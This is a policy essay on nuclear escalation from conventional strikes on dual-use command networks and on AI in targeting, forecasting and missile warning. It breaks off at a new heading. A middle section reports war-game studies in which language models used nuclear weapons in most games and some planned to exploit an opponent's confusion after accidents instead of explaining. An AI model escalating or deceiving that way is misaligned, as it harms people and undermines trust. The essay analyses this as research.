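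A state can also arrange its forces so that it has less need to attack shared nodes. NATO has few troops in the Baltic states and plans to reinforce them quickly if Russia invades. Acton thinks this would probably lead the United States to strike deep inside Russia, including at command systems, to buy time for the reinforcements. Stationing a larger force there in advance would reduce that need. This policy does not depend on AI, and it has its own risks, since Russia would certainly find it provocative.

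### How small losses add up

Planners might also strike only nodes the enemy can spare. If six relays can carry orders to a nuclear missile brigade, losing one hardly matters. But the same reasoning seems to justify the next strike, and the one after that.

Suppose any one of the six relays can transmit the order, and each surviving relay has an independent 20 percent chance of being out of action for ordinary wartime reasons. The order fails to get through only if all the surviving relays are down at once.

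| Relays the attacker has left standing | Chance that an order fails to get through |
|---|---|
| 6 | 0.006% |
| 5 | 0.03% |
| 4 | 0.16% |
| 3 | 0.8% |
| 2 | 4% |
| 1 | 20% |
| 0 | 100% |

Each relay lost multiplies the risk by five, so the first loss adds less than 0.03 percentage points, while the fifth adds 16. An air force, a navy and a cyber unit could each knock out two relays and believe that plenty remained if nobody was counting the total.

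Warning systems have a similar weakness because they rely on two kinds of sensor, satellites and radars. One team might attack the satellites and another the radars, each assuming that the other sensors will still work, and together they would blind the enemy. Acton and colleagues warn that losing its satellites alone might lead Russia to ready its missiles for launch.

The table is also too optimistic if the relays can fail together. Six relays that run the same faulty software may offer little more protection than one. This matters more as the United States replaces analogue equipment with digital in its nuclear command system, a change the Atlantic Council describes.

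One remedy is to keep a running count of everything the enemy has lost, whoever destroyed it. Software is well suited to this, and it could warn a planner when earlier losses have made a spare relay essential. But the count has to include what allies destroy. Wan notes that Ukraine reportedly didn't tell the United States about Spider Web beforehand, so an American count would have been out of date as soon as the attack began.

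The network's owner can do more about this than the attacker can. An American official called the existing warning satellites "big, fat, juicy targets," and the United States plans to spread their work across more satellites in different orbits, as SIPRI describes. Losing any one satellite would then matter less. It is less clear how such a network would fare under sustained attack. Burdette (2025) notes the conventional wisdom that attackers in space have an overwhelming advantage.

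The owner could also build separate equipment for nuclear forces. The correct label for that equipment would then be "nuclear" rather than "both," and an attacker who wanted only a conventional advantage would have no reason to hit it. Acton says both approaches involve trade-offs and the best design is far from clear.

### Would planners act differently if they knew?

Although a map seems unlikely to solve the dual-use problem, optimists have a good argument that it could still help, because planners often don't know what they are risking. A targeting officer who sees only a conventional command post has no reason to look for another target or ask a superior. If the map also showed the post's nuclear role, any decision to risk nuclear command would at least be deliberate.

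Suppose a target list includes 100 dual-use nodes, and planners know that 40 of them are dual-use. A correct map reveals the other 60. If commanders then remove a third of those from the list, the attacker makes 20 fewer dangerous strikes. The one-third figure is a guess, but the map helps as long as the figure is above zero.

The attacks on Russian radars and bombers don't refute this. They became well known partly because the targets were obvious. If an air force destroyed an ordinary-looking relay without realising it served nuclear missiles, outsiders would probably never hear about it, so the public record makes ignorance look rarer than it is.

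Acton partly agrees with the optimists. He thinks awareness of the danger could by itself lead to less provocative war plans and more restraint in a crisis, but says it wouldn't always be enough. The purpose of an incidental attack is to gain a conventional advantage, and that advantage remains after an analyst has labelled the node. A commander who is losing aircraft every day to missiles directed from a command post will want to destroy it, even if the map shows that it also serves nuclear forces.

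For this reason, Acton wants a senior Pentagon official to weigh escalation risks when the military buys equipment, writes war plans and manages crises. He says the job currently "tends to fall between the bureaucratic cracks." A function map would make that official much more effective by showing which strikes deserve attention. Without someone who has the authority to say no, commanders with the map might just take the same risks knowingly.

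### Fewer errors per strike, but more strikes

AI may also make it possible to attack many more targets. The United States struck 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the war with Iran, including 2,000 command-and-control centres, according to White House figures cited in the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *How AI-enabled Targeting Could Intensify Global Arms Competition*.

The expected number of harmful mistakes is the number of strikes multiplied by the error rate. If a military makes 20 strikes, and each has a 5 percent chance of damaging nuclear command by mistake, it should expect one such mistake. If AI cuts the error rate tenfold, to 0.5 percent, but the military makes 200 strikes, it should still expect one. The chance of at least one mistake barely changes, from 64 percent to 63 percent.

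This argument is weaker if the map never mislabels a node, because ten times as many strikes would still produce no labelling errors. But some weapons would still miss their targets, and commanders would still attack some dual-use nodes on purpose. If they accept the nuclear risk in 1 percent of strikes, a campaign of 200 strikes would include two such attacks, and a campaign of 2,000 would include 20.

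It is also unclear how much AI increases the number of strikes. The Australian Institute of International Affairs repeats a report that American forces hit more targets in the first four days against Iran than in six months against the Islamic State. This comparison is weak evidence of AI's effect, because Iran had far more bases, factories and air defences to hit. Weapons can also run out before targets do. The war depleted the US Navy's stock of Tomahawk cruise missiles, and the navy asked for a 1,200 percent increase in production. When the supply of missiles limits the number of strikes, better software mostly changes which targets a military hits.

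The number of strikes also affects how carefully anyone can review them. Two thousand command centres in 38 days is about 53 a day. If a senior official spent 20 minutes on each, the reviews would take more than 17 hours a day. If a correct map showed that only one in ten was dual-use, the official could review just those, about five a day, in less than two hours. But if AI then increased the number of strikes tenfold, the reviews would again take more than 17 hours a day.

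## Would the attacked state recognise the restraint?

Suppose the attacker has a good map and its planners use it well. After a week of bombing, they have hit only one of the 50 nodes that serve the enemy's nuclear forces. The war could still turn nuclear if the enemy's leaders mistake that one hit for the start of a disarming attack. Because they can't see the attacker's map or target list, they have to guess why things have stopped working.

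That guess determines *r*, the chance that leaders read a hit as a nuclear threat. A function map mainly lowers *h*, the chance that a hit happens.

### What the attacked state can see

Sparing 49 nodes gives the attacked state some evidence of restraint, because an attacker trying to disarm it would probably have hit more of them. But how much this reassures its leaders depends on how they expect a disarming attack to begin.

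Suppose, with invented numbers, that a leader starts the week believing there is a 10 percent chance that the attacker wants to disarm the country. The leader also thinks that an attacker with purely conventional aims would leave at least 49 nodes alone 80 percent of the time. If the leader thinks a disarming attacker would do so only 20 percent of the time, the week's events should lower the estimate to about 3 percent. If the leader thinks a disarming attacker would hold back as often as a conventional one, to save its strength for one sudden blow, the estimate stays at 10 percent. If, in addition, the lost node is the sort of hub that a disarming attacker would be five times as likely as a conventional one to hit, the same amount of damage raises the estimate to about 36 percent.

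Leaders may not even know that the other 49 nodes survived. Destroying a relay can cut headquarters off from every site beyond it, and a site that has lost contact looks much like one that has been bombed. A strike that the attacker considers small can therefore look large to the attacked state.

The two sides may also value a node differently. The attacker's planners might think a relay is safe to hit because five others can carry the same orders. Its owner might know that two of those five have been broken for months, or that the crews have only practised with the relay that was destroyed.

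The attacked state's leaders may not realise that the attacker spared a relay on purpose. The relay would also survive if the attacker didn't know about it, and a government that has worked hard to hide its relays will tend to think it succeeded. To get credit for restraint, the attacker would have to reveal that it knew where the relays were, which is one of the more frightening things it could tell those leaders.

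A pause in the bombing has a similar problem. The attacker might stop for two days to show that its aims are limited, but air forces also stop to reload, move their tankers and look for targets they missed. A private promise to leave nuclear command alone is easy to make, so an attacker planning a disarming strike would make one too. The attacked state's leaders have more reason to believe restraint that would undermine a disarming strike, such as keeping submarine hunters well away from the waters where their missile submarines patrol. That kind of restraint usually puts the attacker at a military disadvantage, which a function map does little to reduce.

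### What China might conclude

In the influential *Would China Go Nuclear?*, Talmadge (2017) argues that during a conventional American campaign, Chinese leaders could reasonably fear that the United States was trying to destroy their nuclear forces with conventional weapons, or preparing to do so with nuclear ones. The campaign would physically threaten China's ability to retaliate, and the distorting effects of war on perception could make its leaders especially pessimistic about that threat. In her account, they might then see limited nuclear use as their least bad response, despite China's policy of never using nuclear weapons first.

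A function map addresses only part of this problem. According to a summary of Talmadge's article, strikes on missiles, submarines and air defences could alarm China, as could strikes on command systems. Planners using a map that traces only communications might approve an attack on an air-defence radar because no nuclear orders pass through it. But if that radar protects a nuclear missile base, destroying the radar would expose the missiles, and Chinese commanders would notice.

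Kroenig and Massa reject the "use it or lose it" logic altogether. They add that China keeps most of its warheads away from the launchers and, as of 2021, had no robust warning system to support a quick decision under attack. This account is becoming outdated. *Caitlin Talmadge Testimony* (2021) had already described important changes in China's arsenal to a US congressional commission, and the arsenal has grown a great deal since.

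People who disagree about the danger of nuclear escalation differ less over its size than they seem to. Talmadge (2018) wrote that the odds of a war between the United States and China going nuclear were higher than most policymakers and analysts thought. The same essay, republished in Al Majalla as *Beijing’s Nuclear Option*, describes the risk as "not high in absolute terms." Dennis Blair, a retired American admiral, had put the odds of a nuclear exchange "somewhere between nil and zero," and replied in Arcanum's *Would China Go Nuclear?* (2018) that the chances were still very small. He objected that Talmadge assumes the United States would open any conflict with a full-scale air and missile assault. Al Majalla's version of her essay points out that the Pentagon developed its way of fighting against Afghanistan, Iraq, Libya and Serbia, none of which had nuclear weapons. If Blair is right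 that a smaller campaign is possible, it may reassure China more than careful target selection in a large one, because China can at least see how many bombs are falling.

The debate has mostly been American, as Leveringhaus (2017) observes in *Article Review 85*, a review of Talmadge's article. Chinese experts have tended to see the matter differently. The World (2019) reports on interviews with 24 members of China's nuclear strategy community, who thought a conventional war with the United States was very unlikely to turn nuclear. They considered limited nuclear war basically impossible because once either side used a single weapon, both would have strong incentives to escalate quickly. They thought that knowing this should deter either side from using one.

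This is a problem for Talmadge's argument, because a government that doesn't believe in limited nuclear war has little reason to try it. But it isn't very reassuring. *Dangerous Confidence?*, a 2019 article on Chinese views of escalation, warns that Chinese experts' confidence that a conventional war wouldn't turn nuclear may make it harder for China to identify the risks. American experts worry more about inadvertent escalation but are more confident that nuclear use could stay limited. The article argues that the two views together could push a war rapidly towards unlimited nuclear use. Cunningham's more recent finding that Chinese specialists are well aware of the danger suggests that some of their confidence has faded, but those specialists may not be the people interpreting damage reports in a war.

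### Wars that stayed conventional

Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, although states have deployed dual-capable weapons in many crises. Kroenig and Massa treat this as their most important evidence and look at three sets of cases.

During the Cold War, camera-carrying versions of American nuclear bombers routinely flew into Soviet airspace, and Soviet fighters sometimes shot them down. In the Korean War, Soviet pilots secretly fought nuclear-capable American bombers while American leaders made nuclear threats. Moscow could not have known whether the aircraft carried nuclear weapons. India used Mirage 2000 fighters, the mainstay of its airborne nuclear force, against Pakistani troops in 1999, 2002 and 2019. Indian sources say Pakistan also used nuclear-capable aircraft in 2019.

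These cases show that governments don't panic whenever they see an aircraft that might carry a nuclear bomb. They are much weaker evidence of how a government would react to losing part of its own nuclear command. On that question, Kroenig and Massa rely on the 1991 Gulf War, which opened with perhaps the most complete destruction of a country's command system in modern warfare. Saddam Hussein had chemical weapons but did not use them, even as bombs struck command posts in Baghdad.

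They call Iraq an imperfect analogue, and it is a rather distant one. Three nuclear powers raised the threat of nuclear retaliation if Iraq used chemical weapons, and Iraq had no nuclear weapons with which to respond. Saddam's restraint may show only that the threat worked. A government that could destroy American cities would be in a much stronger position to threaten escalation.

Kroenig and Massa also argue that a misreading would often come too late to matter. If a state detects a bomber 100 kilometres away, flying at 1,000 kilometres an hour, it has about six minutes to verify the threat, reach its leaders, decide and fire. This argument is persuasive for a single bomber, but a campaign that wears down a command network over two weeks gives leaders plenty of time to become frightened and act on their fear.

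They acknowledge that there has never been a large war between nuclear powers, or a blinding attack on the command system of a nuclear-armed state. Even if ten independent attacks of that kind had all passed without nuclear use, the usual 95 percent confidence limit would allow a risk of up to 26 percent per attack. The real number is zero, or one if India's strike on an air base near Pakistan's nuclear headquarters in May 2025 counts. A single attack without nuclear use is compatible with almost any level of risk.

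Past conflicts may also have stayed contained because people worked hard to contain them. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, argue that the risk of a Cold War proxy conflict growing into a war between the great powers was high throughout, and that the two sides managed to prevent one, sometimes only barely. They relied partly on direct communication with each other and on having hours to decide. A war in which each side attacks the other's communications would threaten both that contact and the time to decide.

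Kroenig and Massa want Washington to tell its adversaries in advance to expect attacks on their dual-capable weapons and nuclear command in any major conventional war, which is nearly the opposite of sparing nuclear command. If Beijing regarded such strikes as normal, it would have less reason to read them as the start of a disarming attack, so the warning could lower *r* without any map. But Beijing would also learn from the warning that its launch orders might not get through, which is a reason to prepare to fire sooner.

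### What cyberattacks add

Schneider's *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* reviews the larger body of evidence on cyber operations. It includes large datasets of cyber incidents between states, studies of hacking within conventional wars, war games, and survey experiments on how people respond to cyberattacks. All four kinds of research suggest that cyber operations aren't associated with greater violence in crises, and in some cases may help to calm them.

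Scholars offer several explanations. Cyberattacks usually do little physical damage, and the damage doesn't last. They are hard to prepare and keep ready, so they are poorly suited to coercion. They arouse less emotion than more visible uses of force. Civilian and military networks also depend on each other so heavily that states may hold back to avoid harming themselves.

If people stay calm because hacking a computer kills nobody, they may not stay calm when a missile destroys a bunker with officers inside. The evidence therefore suggests that a planner who has to interfere with a dual-use node should hack or jam it instead of bombing it, but it gives little reason to be confident that the attacked state would stay calm after a bombing. The experiments are also limited because members of the public and war-game players know that nobody will really die.

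Schneider's own objection is that the risk depends on the shape of the network. The internet can keep working after losing a great many nodes because it has so many small ones and alternative routes, but a network built around a few large hubs can fail after losing very few. Nuclear command tends to rely on a few hubs at the top, because governments want tight control over who can order a launch. Schneider expects the highest risk of inadvertent nuclear use where nuclear and conventional forces share large hubs with few routes between them. If that is right, even hundreds of uneventful attacks on ordinary networks are weak evidence of what would follow an attack on one shared hub.

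She considers attacks that corrupt data the most dangerous kind, because operators who find one false reading may stop trusting the rest. That would also make restraint harder to see. A government that no longer believes its own damage reports can't be reassured by a report that 49 of its 50 nodes are intact.

### Could AI forecast the reaction?

If history can't tell planners how an enemy's leaders would react, perhaps software could. Peters, writing in August 2026, imagines asking a model what China would do if the United States destroyed a naval base on Hainan island with conventional weapons. The model might give these answers:

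| Chinese response | Chance |
|---|---|
| Large-scale conventional attacks on American bases in Guam and Japan | 68% |
| Nothing | 20% |
| A nuclear attack on the American base in Guam | 10% |
| A nuclear attack on Hawaii | 2% |

The figures are illustrative. Peters says that to produce real ones, the Pentagon would need programs that model Chinese decision-making and individual leaders, assumptions about China's objectives, an up-to-date list of everyone's forces, and a sense of how much each side thinks is at stake. Commanders would treat the result as "a single input" and make the decision themselves. He argues that if AI can predict such reactions better than people can, it would be irresponsible not to use it.

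The Hainan forecast implies a 12 percent chance of nuclear use, but that figure is hard to check. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 12 percent of the days given a 12 percent chance of rain. Testing the Hainan forecast in the same way, to within five percentage points, would take about 160 comparable strikes on a nuclear power, and there have been none.

A single real case would hardly help distinguish between models. Suppose the chance of nuclear use is 12 percent under one model and 2 percent under another, and China does not use nuclear weapons. That outcome favours the more optimistic model by only 0.98 to 0.88, or about 1.1 to 1.

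The risks planners might accept are also much smaller than those in the example. In the earlier relay example, the limit was 0.2 percentage points. Showing from experience alone that the risk was that low would take about 1,500 comparable strikes without a nuclear response.

One partial substitute is to have a model forecast hundreds of smaller Chinese reactions, such as whether Beijing will answer an arms sale with sanctions or an exercise, which would build a record that anyone could check. A good record would be a reason to take the model seriously in an ordinary crisis, but it would be weaker evidence about a war in which China's leaders had lost contact with some of their missiles. Testing a model on past crises is less useful, because its training data probably includes how they ended.

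Even a badly calibrated model might rank two strikes correctly. If it gives one a 12 percent risk and the other 3 percent, both figures could be far too high and the second strike could still be safer. But China's reaction depends on what its leaders think they have lost, so a model that counts only the damage the Americans intended may get the ranking wrong too.

China could also try to influence the forecast. If Beijing learned that American planners ruled out any strike with a predicted nuclear risk above 10 percent, it would have a reason to sound more willing to use nuclear weapons than it was.

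### Language models in simulated crises

Three studies show how language models behave in simulated crises. The most widely cited result comes from *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), a King's College London study in which AI used nuclear weapons in 95 percent of simulated conflicts. Peters mentions this result as a reason to keep the launch decision with humans.

Payne had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two invented nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, both players assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's next move and announced an intention. They then simultaneously chose actions, which didn't have to match their announcements and ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. To simulate accidents, the game sometimes made a nuclear-level move more extreme than the player had chosen.

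At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games. A player reached all-out nuclear war only three times, twice because of a simulated accident. None of the models made a concession, even when losing.

The rules and the briefings help explain the 95 percent. The player that escalated further on a given turn generally gained territory, and gained more when the gap was wider. In one scenario, both players were briefed that whoever struck first would probably survive and whoever hesitated faced annihilation. Payne calls the scenarios deliberately artificial and says that 21 games are too few for firm statistics. He thinks such simulations could be a powerful tool, but only if researchers calibrate them against known patterns of human reasoning.

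The models' forecasts are more relevant to Peters's proposal than their choices are. Payne scored the forecasts on a scale where all-out nuclear war is 1,000.

| Model | Average error | Forecasts within 50 points | Underestimates of 200 points or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85 | 66% | 6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97 | 59% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 149 | 51% | 8% |

These are decent scores, but a forecast counted as accurate if it landed within 50 points. Major conventional operations score 80 and nuclear signalling scores 125, so a model could predict one when the other happened and still count as accurate. The models were also forecasting other language models, whose recent moves they could see in full.

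GPT-5.2 was so restrained in the open-ended games that it lost all four it played against other models, which noticed the restraint and took advantage of it. Its opponents misjudged it most when a game had a deadline. In one 12-turn game, Claude was close to winning on turn 11 and wrote that GPT-5.2's failure to follow through on a nuclear threat "suggests their resolve may be cracking." Claude expected a nuclear demonstration, but GPT-5.2 threatened a strategic nuclear attack and won.

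This result is discouraging for a state that hopes its restraint will be rewarded. The opponents recognised the restraint but saw it as weakness, and then wrongly assumed that it would continue. In the simulated accidents, only the player whose move had gone wrong knew that it was an accident, and some models planned to exploit the other side's confusion instead of explaining. Human leaders might behave differently.

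Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) got much less escalatory answers by asking simpler questions in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*. Experts wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, 76 of them about escalation, and the researchers gave every version of each scenario to eight models five times, collecting about 380,000 responses. In the escalation scenarios, the models recommended nuclear use less than 2 percent of the time, and either a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8 to 23 percent of responses, depending on the model.

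GPT-5.2 took part in both studies, so model quality alone doesn't explain the difference. Part of it comes from repetition. If each decision carried a 2 percent chance of nuclear use, the chance of at least one use in a game with two players and 16 turns would be 48 percent. The rest of the difference presumably comes from the rewards, deadlines and rivalry in Payne's games.

The benchmark answers were also unstable. All five runs agreed on only 43 percent of the escalation questions, and on 24 percent a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Averaged across the models, nuclear threats and nuclear use made up 31 percent of answers when North Korea was making the decision and 10 percent when the United States was. Jensen and colleagues point out that some of this difference may be appropriate, since states have different nuclear policies, but they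 have no correct answers or human responses to compare it with.

An older study, *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024), did have human responses. It gave 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, a fictional crisis between the United States and China near Taiwan, and had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o simulate teams playing the same game. None of the 21 possible actions was nuclear. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the actions about as often as the humans did. The figure was 10 for GPT-4 and nine for GPT-4o, so the more capable models did not imitate the humans better. Simulating players who were pacifists or "aggressive sociopaths" made no significant difference.

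All three of those models are long out of date, but the finding about personality bears directly on Peters's plan to model individual Chinese leaders. Newer models may do better, and the benchmark shows that they at least distinguish between countries. But in Payne's results, each model kept its own style whether it was playing the cautious president or the unpredictable premier. The human comparison is also limited, because Lamparth and colleagues say their experts leaned towards an American perspective. A model that imitated them perfectly would have learned how Americans handle such a crisis.

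### Playing a leader is different from predicting one

Having a model play China's leader a thousand times would be a poor way to produce Peters's percentages. If the model used nuclear weapons in 100 games, the resulting forecast of 10 percent would measure how much the model's choices vary from run to run. China's leader will decide once, for reasons that may not be in the model at all.

A model's choices also reflect its training. Payne suspects that GPT-5.2 held back because its developers had rewarded it for harmless answers, though he can't prove it. Real leaders have had no such training, but they have families, rivals and a fear of dying. Payne suggests that the models' lack of fear may help explain how readily they used nuclear weapons. Training for harmlessness would make a model more restrained than a leader and a lack of fear would make it less so, but nobody knows which effect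 is larger.

A model could forecast a leader's decisions well even if it would decide differently in the leader's place, just as a gentle historian can predict what a brutal king will do. Researchers should therefore test forecasting directly, by asking the model for a probability before the event and scoring it afterwards. Payne's games came close to this by recording each forecast before the opponent's move was known, although the opponents were machines.

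Planners can also use a model without relying on its percentages. They could describe the damage from a planned strike as Beijing would see it, leave out the American target list, and ask the model for every explanation that fits. If a disarming attack fits as well as a limited campaign, China's leaders probably couldn't recognise the restraint, and the planners could change the strike before it happens.

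## Could AI help the attacked state judge what is happening to it?

The attacked state's analysts have to explain the damage too, and they may have only minutes. Suppose one of their warning radars stops sending data in the second week of a war, and a satellite then picks up what look like missiles rising from enemy territory. The analysts have to work out whether the missiles are real, where they are going and whether the loss of the radar is related. If AI helped them get this right, it could lower *r*, the chance that leaders read a conventional attack as a nuclear threat.

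### Thirty minutes, step by step

Attack characterization has five steps. Sensors detect a launch, track the missiles and confirm the first report with a second kind of sensor. Analysts then estimate the targets and the purpose, and someone tells the leader. An intercontinental missile takes about 30 minutes to fly from Russia to the United States. *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair 2019) describes how the American system would use that time.

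| Minutes after launch | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | An infrared satellite detects the missile's exhaust |
| 4 | Warning teams report no, medium or high confidence that nuclear missiles threaten North America |
| 4–9 | If confidence is medium or high, staff notify the president and get advisers on the line |
| 9–10 | The head of Strategic Command briefs the president on the threat and the possible responses |
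| 10–15 | Ground radars detect the missiles, warning teams confirm the attack and computers update the predicted targets |
| 10–17 | The president deliberates |
| 17–22 | The president gives an order, the Pentagon transmits it and missile crews authenticate it |
| 22–27 | American land-based missiles launch |
| 27–30 | The first Russian warheads explode |

This leaves the president about seven minutes to think. The Congressional Research Service cites estimates of less than ten, and a timeline by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, puts the figure at two or three at best.

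Even the first step, detecting a launch, is difficult because a satellite has to distinguish a missile's exhaust from solar glare, the aurora and other interference. Hayes (2026), in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16*, examines American warning procedures from 2011. According to these procedures, the balance between catching every launch and avoiding false reports can be adjusted somewhat, but the potential for false reports "can never be eliminated."

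In Blair's timeline, the president hears about the attack before the radars can confirm it. Chambers, Warden and colleagues (2019) write in *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment*, a study that Congress requested, that a warning must satisfy dual phenomenology (detection by two different types of sensor) before the military treats it as a viable threat. If both accounts are right, the president could be hearing the nuclear options before a second type of sensor has confirmed the attack.

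The timeline also limits how much time AI could save. Software can't make a missile rise into a radar's view any sooner, and it probably can't much shorten the five minutes that staff may need to reach the president and the advisers. About three minutes pass between the satellite's first detection and the warning teams' report. If AI did the teams' work instantly, and every later step moved up, the president would have about ten minutes instead of seven.

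### Where software could help

*Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Mishra and Reiner, 2025) reports that existing American missile-warning software follows fixed rules and that people check the results. It also describes Pathfinder, a newer system that combines data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors for NORAD, the American-Canadian command that watches for attacks on North America. NORAD used to keep such data in separate systems.

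Agahi also describes machine-learning software that the contractor Northrop Grumman was developing for the US Space Force in 2024. It uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to assess whether the object is likely to be a missile. Agahi adds that other software could compare the heat of a suspected launch with records of earlier launches, or look for odd readings that suggest a broken sensor.

These tools would be most useful when sensors disagree. Suppose a satellite reports a launch, but the radar that should detect the missiles does not. The missiles may not have come into the radar's view yet, the radar may be broken, or sunlight may have caused a false alarm on the satellite. A program could check all three possibilities within seconds by calculating when the missiles should appear on radar, testing whether the radar is still tracking objects known to be in orbit, and working out where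 the sun was.

Past false alarms suggest that fairly simple checks would catch some faults. In June 1980 a chip failed in a NORAD computer that sent out routine messages giving the number of missile launches, normally "000." The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) reports that the fault turned some zeros into twos, so command posts read that 2 and then 200 submarine-launched missiles were on their way. Bomber crews started their engines. But different command posts didn't always display the same numbers, as PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* notes, and the raw data from the warning sensors showed no launches. A program without machine learning could have flagged the fault immediately by comparing the messages with the sensor data.

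Sometimes the sensor itself is wrong. In October 1979 a radar at Mount Hebo in Oregon registered an object from space as a submarine-launched missile, according to the National Security Archive's *New Information on False Missile Alerts and Threat Assessment Conference Calls, 1977-1980*. Software could compare such a track with a catalogue of objects in orbit and with satellite observations of the supposed launch point.

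An intrusion is harder to recognise than a fault, because an intruder will try to make the false data consistent. Chambers and colleagues mention the risk of a third party hacking the American warning system to trigger a false alarm. Software could look for a missile track that appears on a command post's screen but not in the radar's own records. But if the intruder has also got into the radar, analysts would need a sensor on a separate network to expose the deception.

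### What the sensors don't record

Better analysis can't recover information that no sensor recorded. Satellites measure a missile's heat, and radars measure its position and speed. If the same missile can carry a nuclear or a conventional warhead, these measurements may not show which one is on board. A Chinese expert argued that once an American Tomahawk cruise missile is in the air, it is virtually impossible to tell which kind of warhead it carries, according to *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* (Richter and Tom, 2026), an article from the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research organisation.

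AI-assisted warning, which Johnson suggests could help Beijing tell nuclear from conventional weapons, would therefore have to rely largely on indirect clues, such as which base fired a missile and where it is heading. These clues are sometimes informative, since two hundred missiles heading for silos look very different from four heading for an air base. But the four could still be a limited nuclear strike, which is the kind of nuclear attack leaders would have most reason to expect during a conventional war.

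Software has even less evidence of the attacker's intention. It might establish within a minute that a bomb destroyed the radar, ruling out a power cut or a hacker. But the wreckage would look the same whether the attacker wanted to help its conventional missiles get through or to hide a nuclear attack, so leaders would still have to make a political judgement about which it was.

### What one alarm means

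Even a very accurate classifier can produce alarms that are mostly false. Suppose one ambiguous event in 1,000 is a real nuclear attack, and a classifier flags 99 percent of attacks and 1 percent of harmless events. Out of 100,000 events, 100 are attacks, and the classifier flags 99 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 harmless events. Only 99 of the 1,098 alarms, or about 9 percent, are therefore real attacks.

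These numbers are invented, but false alarms were common in the real system. Between January 1979 and June 1980, the Americans held 3,703 routine conferences about their missile-warning displays, according to The Harvard Crimson's *How Likely Is Accidental Nuclear War*. They held another 148 because the displays seemed to show a possible attack, though there was none.

A second sensor of equal quality helps a lot if its mistakes are independent of the first one's. It flags 98 of the 99 attacks that the first sensor caught, but only 10 of the 999 false alarms. If both sensors raise an alarm, the chance of a real attack is 98 in 108, or about 91 percent.

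Dual phenomenology checks a warning with two kinds of sensor because different things tend to cause false alarms in each. Sunlight on clouds may trigger a false alarm from an infrared satellite, but radar won't detect a missile there. If radar mistakes an old rocket in orbit for a missile, the satellite won't have detected a launch. The benefit shrinks quickly if the same thing can cause a false alarm in both sensors.

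| Share of the first sensor's false alarms that also fool the second | Chance of a real attack if both raise an alarm |
|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | 91% |
| 10% | 50% |
| 50% | 16% |
| 100% | 9% |

Two classifiers that use the same satellite data, or two copies of one model, would be near the bottom of the table. Their agreement adds little evidence, though it may look like confirmation.

Requiring two alarms also raises the share of attacks missed, in this example from 1 percent to about 2 percent, and makes commanders wait for the slower sensor. A government that fears a disarming attack more than a false alarm may not accept this.

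### China's hopes for combined data

China may be making that choice. The Pentagon says China has large radars and infrared satellites that can detect intercontinental missiles early enough for it to launch a counterstrike before they land. So it has the two kinds of sensor that dual phenomenology requires, but Richter and Tom conclude that it probably doesn't have that safeguard.

They find that Chinese experts mostly look for technical solutions to false alarms. Several hope that AI will improve the data, sort real alarms from false ones and give leaders more time to decide. Researchers linked to the Chinese military have published designs in which a model combines measurements from several sensors into one assessment. Such a model can reduce the effect of errors in any one sensor and keep working if a sensor fails. But an officer who sees only "attack, 97 percent" may not be able to tell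 whether the satellite and the radar each detected the missiles or the model relied almost entirely on one.

In principle, a single combined verdict could be as convincing as two independent alarms if its false-alarm rate were about 1 in 10,000, using the numbers above. But such a low rate would be hard to show. To be 95 percent confident of it, testers would need about 30,000 harmless but ambiguous events without a single false alarm. At the rate of the 148 American conferences, collecting that many would take about 300 years. Checking that a single sensor's rate is below 1 percent would take only about 300 events, or three years. The further assumption that two sensors fail independently would rest mainly on physics, which is easier to defend than a claim about how a model would behave in events nobody has seen.

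China's emphasis on speed makes this more worrying. Richter and Tom cite a 2018 analysis of 904 Chinese technical writings on AI, which found that the writers, unlike American military analysts, worried mainly about missing real attacks. More recently, the director of a research office in China's missile force won praise for removing security measures that slowed command and control.

The evidence is indirect, however, because it comes from journals and official statements rather than launch procedures. Richter and Tom say it is hard to know with high confidence whether China has a two-source rule. Chinese experts also know about the danger, and one wrote in the military's newspaper in 2021 that false alarms in 1980 and 1983 were a reason not to automate nuclear retaliation. The combined verdict might be only one of several things Chinese officers check.

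### The alarm of November 1979

On 9 November 1979, screens at several American command centres showed a full-scale Soviet missile attack. At least ten fighters took off, as did the president's emergency command aircraft, though the president was not aboard. The attack was a simulation that had got into the live warning system. Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, says a technician loaded a training tape by mistake. The National Security Archive calls that story a distortion and says test software somehow transferred its simulated attack to the regular display.

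Lin argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* that an AI responsible for combining all the early-warning data would almost certainly have mistaken a realistic training tape for a real attack. Such a tape would supply all the sensor data that a real attack would produce. A person or system could recognise the warning as false only by looking beyond those data.

Declassified records complicate this argument. In *NORAD False Alarm*, Odom (1979) passed on an explanation that Defence Secretary Harold Brown had written for President Carter. According to Brown, the false data were in NORAD's computer, not in the sensors. The warning satellites were working normally and showed no evidence of an attack. The radars were also working and detected no submarine-launched missiles, although NORAD's display showed more than 200. Officers at command posts with direct links to the sensors noticed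 inconsistencies within a minute. A conference judged the threat false in less than six minutes, without involving the president.

Lin is therefore probably right about an AI that took its data from NORAD's computer, but an AI with direct links to the satellites and radars could have noticed the mismatch, perhaps faster than the officers did. In this case, the design of the network matters as much as the quality of the AI. If engineers replaced the separate links with one AI-generated picture for every command post, they would remove the check that let people catch the mistake in 1979.

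Training could make an AI even easier to fool in this way. No country has recorded a large nuclear missile attack, so developers have to use simulated ones. A classifier trained on these might have been especially confident that the 1979 simulation was a real attack, because the simulation would have looked just like its training data.

### The same alarm during a war

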